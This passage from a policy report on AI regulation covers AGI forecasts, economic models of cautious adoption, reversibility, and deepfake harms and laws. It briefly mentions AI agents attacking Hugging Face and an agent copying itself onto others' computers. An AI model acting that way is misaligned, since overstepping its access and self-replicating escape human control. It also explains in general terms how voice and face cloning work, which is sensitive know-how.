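| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039, with a range of 2028 to 2050 | No slowdown and no catastrophe first |
| Metaculus, harder question | A general AI that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Metaculus, easier question | A "weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests, including a maths exam | August 2028 | None |
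| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Anthropic | AI that could do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | The present trend continues |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how the forecasts define AI. A system could pass Metaculus's maths exam and still be a poor substitute for a lawyer. But Sentinel's date is 11 years earlier than the experts' even though Sentinel asked about a more capable system, so definitions can't explain that gap. Part of the reason may be that Sentinel assumed governments and companies don't slow AI down, while the experts were free to assume that they will. A legislator considering a slowdown therefore can't treat 2039 as a prediction of what will happen if she votes for one.

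Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows three researchers at AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All three moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. FutureSearch, which tracks such changes, attributes the second move to rapid progress at Anthropic. FutureSearch defines AGI more loosely than the expert panel did, as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. A law shouldn't depend on the latest date given by specialists when two of them reversed direction within months.

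Some signs suggest that the expert panel's dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Software is only a small part of the panel's definition of AGI, so this doesn't show that 2050 is wrong. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours also doubts that AI researchers are good forecasters, but the superforecasters' median date for AGI in this survey was only three years earlier than the experts'.

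These are dates for AI capabilities, not for a catastrophe. A model well short of AGI might help an amateur start a pandemic, so catastrophe could come before AGI. AGI could also arrive and never cause one. The view that catastrophe is decades away therefore combines a claim about capability with a claim about danger, and the median of 2050 doesn't support either very well. A target of 2028 for an automated researcher also doesn't show that anything terrible will happen that year.

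### How long a law takes

The EU's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties apply in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
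| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws cover | 7 years 3 months |

The last two stages were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendments added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery that applied from December 2026. That was about a year after the Commission proposed changing the Act, so amending the law was evidently much quicker than writing it.

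A single state can also move faster than the EU. California's legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and passed it in August. But after a law passes, an agency still has to hire people who know how to test a model, and companies need time to comply.

If a new law took as long as the last stage of the AI Act, a little over seven years, a law started in 2032 would apply in 2039. By the experts' median answers, there would be a 20 per cent chance that AGI had arrived first. For a law started in 2043, the chance would be 40 per cent. A government that wants to be ready should therefore plan around the early part of the range rather than wait until just before the median date.

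Starting early may also be cheap. Suppose an office of specialists costs $50 million a year, and a government sets it up ten years before it is needed. The extra cost is $500 million. For an accident that would cost society $1 trillion, this is worth paying if the head start cuts the probability by more than 0.05 percentage points.

Collingridge's dilemma is still a reason not to write detailed technical rules in 2026 for the systems of 2050. It is a much weaker reason to delay the slow parts of regulation, such as hiring staff and giving them the power to demand documents, because these would be useful whatever the systems looked like.

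### If knowledge comes with time

A legislator who has time to wait still has to ask what she would learn by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes an economic case for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back and go on causing damage. One of the paper's examples is schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

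Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is good news. If *μ* is the probability that there will be a disaster, and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, the belief changes over time like this:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability *μ* starts at 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so *λ* is 0.05. If nothing goes wrong, *μ* falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year, and is about 13 per cent after 10 years, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40.

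A sector should switch when its gain from using the new technology now is greater than its expected loss. The expected loss is the likely arrival rate of a disaster, times the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, times the present value of what it would lose. That value is the future damage plus the output of the old technology, minus the output of the new one. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage can switch early. Dangerous sectors have to wait until *μ* has fallen and the new technology's advantage over the old one has grown.

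Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors would be unable to return to the old technology after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

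In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it does grows with its abilities, as it would if better language models wrote more persuasive disinformation. At the model's discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss of $1 that grows by 2.6 per cent a year is equivalent to losing about $71 today, or $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The benefits also stretch so far into the future that a delay of a few years loses relatively little of their value.

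This result holds only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. That probably applies to AI that drafts advertisements but not to AI that controls a power grid. If nobody knows how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large justifies a longer wait, even when the expected damage is small.

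Private companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for the platforms. They suggest taxing each sector according to the harm its companies would do to everyone else. If that required too much information, a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen, and let the others choose whether to adopt it.

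The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative and depend heavily on *λ*. If a disaster took 5 years on average to arrive instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in about 21 years at the lower growth rate, because a long period without one would be much better evidence of safety.

A more serious weakness is that people in this model learn at the same speed whether or not anyone is using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread. The assumption also fits a small country reasonably well, because it can watch what happens in bigger ones. But if every country held back, there would be fewer accidents to learn from.

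### If knowledge comes from use

Gans changes this assumption. In his two-period model, harm comes to light only when people use AI. If AI is harmful and a share *x* of society adopts it in the first period, there is a probability *x* that everyone finds out before the second. Full adoption therefore always reveals whether AI is harmful.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 5. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If there is a 25 per cent chance that AI is harmful, the expected payoff from full adoption in the first period is 1 − 0.25 × 5, or −0.25. Because this is negative, society should not adopt AI if it will learn nothing more about whether AI is harmful.

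But suppose society can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption loses 0.25 on average in the first period and reveals whether AI is safe. There is a 75 per cent chance that it is, in which case society keeps it and gains another 1. After discounting, this is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, for a total of 0.425. Never adopting is worth zero, so society should adopt fully to find out. At a 15 per cent chance of harm the total is 1.015, so full adoption is still best.

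In general, if *μ* is the chance of harm, *b* the benefit, *d* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period, full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*. This is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), which is about 32 per cent here. Gans's January 2024 draft misprints the denominator as *d* − *δb*, which would raise the limit to 46 per cent. Adoption would then appear worthwhile at a 40 per cent chance of harm, where his own expression for the payoff gives a loss of 0.46.

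Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so whatever share of society adopts AI in the first period has to keep it in the second. If society adopts fully in the second period unless it has learned of harm, the expected payoff is:

(*x* + 0.9)(1 − 5*μ*) + 3.6*μx*(1 − *x*)

The last term, the value of learning, is zero when nobody adopts, because nobody learns anything, and when everybody adopts, because the warning comes too late to help anyone. The payoff is highest when *x* is 1/2 + (1 − 5*μ*)/(7.2*μ*). At a 15 per cent chance of harm, this is about 73 per cent adoption. At 25 per cent, it is better not to adopt at all, because the formula's 36 per cent adoption has an expected payoff of −0.11.

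| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | About 73% |
| 22% | Full | About 44% |
| 25% | Full | None |
| 35% | None | None |

These figures come from Gans's expressions for the payoff, since the draft's printed formula for irreversible adoption is also inconsistent with those expressions. At 22 per cent, a planner who couldn't learn would reject AI, because the expected damage of 1.1 is more than the benefit. If she can learn, she should let nearly half of society adopt it, even though adoption is irreversible. At 15 per cent, she would adopt AI everywhere if she couldn't learn, but if she can, she should hold back about a quarter of society until she knows more.

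Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, summarised its argument in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* as meaning that "there is no reason to delay". That is too strong, because it applies only if society can withdraw AI afterwards. Gans (2024) was more careful in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, where he recommended small-scale experiments that identify harms while they can still be limited.

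Laboratory tests can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose adoption is irreversible, the chance of harm is 25 per cent, and a test would detect the harm, if it exists, half the time. If society waits one period and the test finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to about 14 per cent, and adopting in the second period becomes worthwhile. At the outset, this plan is worth 0.225, whereas without the test the best choice is never to adopt. If the test would detect real harm less than a quarter of the time, a clean result wouldn't lower the chance of harm enough to justify adoption.

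Gans thinks such tests work best when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials mostly do, and work badly when people adapt to it. A trial in schools might find that chatbots demotivate students but miss the later benefits of personal tutoring. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everyone was using it. A legislator could therefore reasonably insist on tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, but expect much less from tests of its effect on public debate.

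Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure for when testing is possible. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited use. After a trial, it either permits public release or withdraws the system. They find that a tax on harm can't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see each developer's beliefs.

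### A limit that moves

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from time with learning from use. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, because it keeps a large share of the gains or because others suffer much of the harm. It may also know things the regulator doesn't.

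One recommendation is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, then raises the cap faster or slower as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do what it likes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. Their long proof rests on a fairly simple idea. Suppose the regulator sets this year's cap at 40 units. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than that cap, so no rule can guarantee society more than the cap is worth on average.

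A cap of 40 leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had chosen the level itself. If the firm goes up to 40, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops at 20, it has either seen bad news or expects to learn something important soon. The firm values the technology more than society does, so any reason good enough to make the firm hold back is also good enough for society to want it to.

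This worst case differs from the one in maximin because it concerns what the firm might know and want. The regulator still weighs the harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-billion danger wouldn't stop all progress.

A tax on scale does not guarantee any limit on the harm to society, as *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows. The paper studies a firm that becomes a little more optimistic each time it sees no disaster. The firm is always just confident enough to pay the tax and carry on, although the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. The danger is greatest when harm comes in rare, large events such as a pandemic, because years without one look like proof of safety. A hard cap stops the firm however optimistic it becomes.

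The speed limit also has a practical advantage. A regulator might announce a strict rule and then, after the firm has scaled up, prefer a looser one. A firm that expects this can push ahead to get the rule changed. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when there are a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the guarantee without the regulator ever having a reason to abandon it. Their result also holds if slowing down gives people time to reduce the danger, for example by developing vaccines or writing laws.

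The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be. To set it, regulators would need an estimate of the danger and a measure of scale. The possible measures, such as computing power, number of users, or how much a system may do unsupervised, could rank the same company differently. The model has one firm and no foreign competitors, so it doesn't cover the common worry that a limit in one country would move development to another.

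Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't done significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a lot. They don't claim that a limit is needed yet. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An adaptive rule would at least require the regulator to decide whether such an event should lower the cap.

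### What can be withdrawn

Reversibility matters in all three models, and it differs greatly among the technologies in the legislator's file.

**Deepfake tools** can be partly withdrawn. A company that runs a face-swapping service on its own computers can remove the feature in an afternoon, but it can't reach copies that people have downloaded. The videos are harder to withdraw than the tool, since a sexual deepfake may keep circulating for years after the service that made it has closed. Use does reveal this harm, because victims often know what has happened to them. Gans's argument for learning from use therefore applies fairly well to deepfake services, provided that someone records the complaints, although people are harmed before anyone learns from them.

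Bot campaigns are easy to stop once someone has identified them, because a platform can delete the accounts, but their effects may not be reversible. Countries rarely rerun an election because some voters had been arguing with bots, and parents who refused a vaccine may not change their minds when the accounts disappear.

Bot networks are also hard to learn from, because researchers struggle to measure their harm, as they do with social media in general. Gans assumes that full use of a harmful technology always exposes the harm. If it does so only some of the time, full adoption in the reversible case with a 25 per cent chance of harm is worthwhile only when use would expose real harm at least 53 per cent of the time. Researchers are unlikely to detect harm from bot networks that often unless platforms have to give them data.

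**Released model weights** can't be withdrawn, so the irreversible column of the table applies. A developer can't release 73 per cent of a model, but it can release one in stages. It could first offer the model through its own website, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring. This lets it learn while it can still change its mind. However, people who use a hosted model can't strip out its safeguards as the researchers did with Meta's model, so the developer would have to try that itself before publishing.

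The use of **autonomous agents**, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, is reversible at first but may not stay that way. A company can switch off agents that run on its own machines. Giving up agents is much harder for a hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, which is the kind of lock-in Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind. An agent that copied itself to somebody else's computers would be even harder to withdraw. Governments could keep adoption by essential services more reversible by requiring those services to be able to run without agents.

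Gans adds that switching away from a harmful technology requires an alternative. He cites nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor design and the industry kept that design, although others might have been safer. He proposes that governments fund research into several kinds of AI, so that an alternative exists if the leading kind proves dangerous.

### Finding out which model applies

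Whether to wait or to learn from use is partly a factual question that governments could investigate. For each serious incident, an agency could check whether the developer's tests had found the problem before release. If they usually had, waiting for test results would be worthwhile. If most problems appeared only after release, Gans would have the better argument about uses that can be withdrawn, and legislators should be more reluctant to allow uses that can't be.

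Agencies could also measure how long harms take to surface by comparing the date a misuse began with the date somebody reported it. A delay of two weeks would let a regulator correct mistakes as they happened. If the delay were three years, a product could reach most of the population before anyone knew something was wrong.

Reversibility is the easiest of these to test. A regulator could ask a hospital to work for a day without its AI systems, or ask a developer to withdraw an old model and record how many customers couldn't manage without it. If the hospital couldn't get through the day, adoption there would already be hard to reverse, whatever the terms of its contract with the supplier.

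## How much harm deepfake video has done

The case for early regulation depends partly on the visible harms being serious. For deepfakes, legislators now have more than anecdotes to go on. Researchers have counted sexual images, the FBI has added up reported losses to AI-related fraud, and the United States has held two national elections since the tools became cheap. The evidence of harm is much stronger for abuse and fraud than for elections.

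### How people make them

A voice generator learns from many people's speech how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm. Given a short recording of someone new, it reduces that voice to a list of numbers, then uses them to read out whatever the user types in that voice. Gizmodo noted after the 2024 elections that commercial tools such as ElevenLabs need only a brief soundbite. Many of these tools have safeguards against impersonation, but anyone can use an open-source model instead.

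Developers train most image generators by adding random speckle to millions of pictures and having the model learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure speckle and removes it in steps, following the user's written request. If the user also supplies a photograph, the model keeps the face, so one picture from a social media profile can be enough to make a fake of someone, whereas older face-swapping software needed hundreds. Video generators clean up many frames together, which keeps the face consistent as the head turns.

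Deepfakes now cost very little to make. In January 2024 a New Orleans street magician cloned President Biden's voice for a call telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. PolitiFact reports that this took him 20 minutes and cost $1. By 2026 campaigns were broadcasting realistic fake videos of opponents speaking to camera, though many AI-made advertisements still looked artificial. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell fake videos from real ones.

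### Sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

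Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models. One picked out images of women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The team checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which suggests about 3 million across the full set, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, while the Times made a cautious count of women only.

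With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 65 per cent figure is less than one percentage point. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

A more serious weakness is that the CCDH counted any realistic image of a person in underwear or swimwear without considering the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people, which are deepfakes, with pictures of people who don't exist. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin instead analyzed about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported.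 That suggests real people were the usual targets, though Grok may not have fulfilled every request.

The conclusion holds even on the very pessimistic assumption that only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images showed real women. Grok would still have posted 180,000 of them in nine days, whereas Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. This compares only volume, since a pornographic video is usually worse than a picture in a bikini.

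Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. One woman might appear in a single image or in hundreds, and the image totals leave out whatever users made privately in Grok's own app. Outsiders also have trouble getting data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent.

X quickly reduced the number of sexualised images being made once it decided to act. On 8 January it restricted image generation to paying users, and the following week it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. But 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on the site on 15 January.

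### Fraud and impersonation

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee stopped doubting it after a video call with what appeared to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million. The case proves that such a fraud can work, but one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

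The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI and involved more than $893 million in losses, out of just over a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. That is about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

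These are reported losses, so they are much better evidence than a security company's projections, but they don't measure deepfakes alone. The FBI's category also covers fake social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The total could therefore include losses to a swindler who used a chatbot to invent a profile but never faked anyone's face or voice. On the other hand, many victims never report a fraud or never realise that the voice on the phone was artificial. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI itself said the total could be too low.

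Criminals would also have taken some of the money without AI. According to the FBI, investment fraud of every kind cost $8.6 billion, of which $632 million was AI-related. More than nine-tenths of the losses had no confirmed link to AI, so swindlers don't need it. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what deepfakes cost. The report for 2026 should give the first indication of a trend.

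Loss figures also leave out impersonations that aren't meant to get money, which can do a lot of damage even if they reach only one person. In 2025 someone cloned the voice of Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, and used it to contact five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust*. The FBI had already warned that people who imitate officials often want access to accounts.

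### The elections of 2024

A political deepfake usually needs a large audience, and its victims are harder to identify. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying manipulated information. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor tested that fear against 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected of AI use in that year's elections.

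Narayanan and Kapoor found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for instance with a voice actor or a video editor, and the figure was never more than a few hundred dollars. Without AI, someone in India cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the American election, such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content among the false stories the News Literacy Project documented.

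They attribute this to limited demand. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and they have only so much time to watch them. Making more fakes therefore has little effect, and distributing them costs as much as before.

WIRED's list includes only the uses that somebody noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that entries may be missing, though they say a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. Their cost comparison also applies only to single items. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for one video, but paying that much for each of a million images would be prohibitive. A man could always have paid a retoucher to make a colleague look naked in a photograph, but hardly anyone did until it was free. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they exclude sexual images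 from their argument and call them a real danger.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, reached a similar conclusion about elections. According to CTech, the institute identified 27 AI-generated disinformation campaigns around the British, French and European Parliament votes but found no evidence that they significantly influenced the results. It also found no measurable effect on the American election. An effect too small to measure could still decide a very close race, but the institute found far less harm than the World Economic Forum had feared.

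### The American midterms and the French candidates

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that spending on AI-made advertisements rose from $50,000 in the 2024 elections to at least $187 million in the 2026 midterms, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026).

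The Wesleyan Media Project's staff look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for signs of AI in the advertisements themselves. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in September, reports that 69 per cent of the 164 advertisements found by then had no disclaimer, so the project probably misses a lot of subtle AI use. The total also includes advertisements that were hardly meant to fool anyone, such as one that put four left-wing politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse.

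Other videos were closer to deception. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican in Georgia, made one in which Senator Jon Ossoff seemed to say he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. In Texas, national Republicans made one in which a fake James Talarico recited social media posts the real one had written years earlier. The words "AI generated" were in small type in a corner, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

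More than 90 per cent of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists told KPBS afterwards that the advertisements hadn't mattered much. This is weak evidence, and before the vote strategists and other experts had said that the deepfakes appeared to be effective. In the Republican primary for the Texas Senate seat, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfakes of Talarico, and Paxton lost. We can't tell from either result what effect the videos had, because nobody knows how the same voters would have behaved without them.

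A poll by a University of California San Diego centre found that 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. The poll does not show whether deepfakes did affect it.

In France, Russian operations targeted at least three likely candidates for the April 2027 presidential election, including Raphaël Glucksmann. A video used a clone of the journalist Edwy Plenel's voice to claim falsely that Glucksmann's partner had tried to bribe the press, as Libertatea's *Rusia se amestecă în alegerile prezidențiale din Franța* reports. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in August, according to Loupia's *Après un deepfake visant Raphaël Glucksmann, le parquet ouvre une enquête* (2026). The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bot network targets Emmanuel Macron's political heir* describes eight fake news videos about another likely candidate, Gabriel Attal,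 that attributed invented quotations to real editors.

Hardly anyone chose to watch the fakes about Attal. The operators bought views to make the videos look popular, but Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian influence operations, estimated that each had only a few hundred genuine views. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, complained that publicity was giving the fakes an audience they had not reached on their own, according to Boursorama's *Présidentielle* (2026). RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) found that the fakes had received wide media coverage although very few people had seen them directly. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that distribution is the hard part. Counts of direct views therefore understate the reach of a false story once newspapers have repeated it.

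### Telling real from fake

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants, who judged videos correctly about 57 per cent of the time. The margin of error included 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Many of those fakes came from older generators, so people may do worse now. But outside the laboratory they also have clues such as who posted the video and whether the story is plausible. One Texas voter told KPBS he remembered seeing AI advertisements because they were "so clearly fake", but he wouldn't have known about any that fooled him.

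Detection software does well on the kinds of deepfake it was trained on and much worse on new ones. Researchers built a test called Deepfake-Eval-2024 from material circulating online in 2024. Open-source video detectors scored about half as high on it as on older tests, by a standard measure of accuracy. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as forensic analysts.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, tested six general chatbots between February and August 2026, including Gemini, Grok and Claude. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) lists GPT-4o, a 2024 model, among the six, so newer systems may do better.

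Even a good detector can flag more genuine videos than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with software that correctly identifies 95 per cent of fakes and 95 per cent of genuine videos. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so more than four-fifths of its alarms are false. A politician whose real recording was among those 495 could cite the result as evidence that the recording was fake.

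### The liar's dividend

This advantage for dishonest people is called the liar's dividend. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily considers it a bigger worry than people falling for fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal and then saw a response that the politician might have given. When they had read about the scandal, a false claim that the story was fake increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. When they had watched it on video, the claim made little difference to support and didn't reduce their general trust in the media.

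The result for video is reassuring, but the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when people had less reason to doubt what they saw. Viewers may be more willing to accept the excuse now.

Genuine footage can also look fake even when nobody lies about it. In 2024 a video spread online of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration, and her mouth didn't seem to match her words. Verdict reports that it was a real recording from 2015. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that mainstream news media and at least one American lawmaker circulated an AI-generated picture of the scene after a Border Patrol agent killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Anyone who wanted to cast doubt on the evidence of the killing could then point to a proven fake.

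### What the evidence supports so far

Deepfakes are an established means of sexual abuse on a very large scale. Deepfake fraud is also established, although the share of fraud that depends on faked faces and voices is unknown. The prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections proved wrong, as did similar warnings when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. The use of deepfakes in elections has indisputably grown in 2026, but nobody has shown that it changed a result. Elections are therefore a clearly weaker argument for a deepfake law than abuse or fraud, and legislators who want one would do better to start with those two. The liar's dividend, in which people escape blame by calling real evidence fake, is plausible. Experiments support it well for written reports but provide little support for video.

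Better data could answer many of the remaining questions. X could give researchers a random sample of Grok's images and their prompts, so they could count the real people in them. The FBI could ask victims whether they had seen or heard a faked person and whether that persuaded them to pay. For elections, a platform could withhold a deepfake advertisement from a randomly chosen tenth of its intended audience, then survey both groups about the candidate. Schiff and her colleagues' video experiment would be the cheapest to repeat, and it would show whether people still accept video of a politician as proof.

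## What deepfake laws have achieved

Deepfake laws are the closest available test of whether early AI rules work, because several are already in force and the harm is visible. Legislators have tried three approaches: requiring platforms to remove fakes, requiring people to label them, and banning the fakes or the tools that produce them. Most of these laws are too new for us to count the victims they have spared, but we can already see whom they bind, which fakes they miss and what courts will allow.

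### Removal within 48 hours

The main American law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, certain intimate images of a person without their consent. These include "digital forgeries", which National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) describes as fakes that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from an authentic image.

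The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty covers websites and apps that mainly host users' posts, but not email or broadband providers, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. A woman who reports a faked picture of herself on Saturday should therefore see it removed by Monday, without hiring a lawyer or finding out who made it. This is an improvement on defamation and privacy law, which usually require her to identify someone to sue.

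The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the platforms' duty. A week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and on the deadline the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which remove the clothing from a photograph, that they seemed to have no process for removal requests. It told them that it had not formally found a violation, but that each violation could cost up to $53,088. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), federal prosecutors in New York also announced the arrest of two people under the Act.

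In late September the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued a platform yet. Nobody has published how many removal requests platforms have received or how many they met on time. The FTC chairman asked platforms to number each request and explain their refusals, so some may now have the records.

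The Act's criminal provisions had been in force for seven months when X's users began asking Grok to undress women in photos last winter, and they evidently didn't deter many people. The removal duty hadn't started. It would have missed many of the pictures anyway, because Grok often put women in bikinis, and an ordinary swimsuit photo probably isn't an "intimate visual depiction" under the Act. The number of new images fell when X restricted the tool, which the Act doesn't require a company to do.

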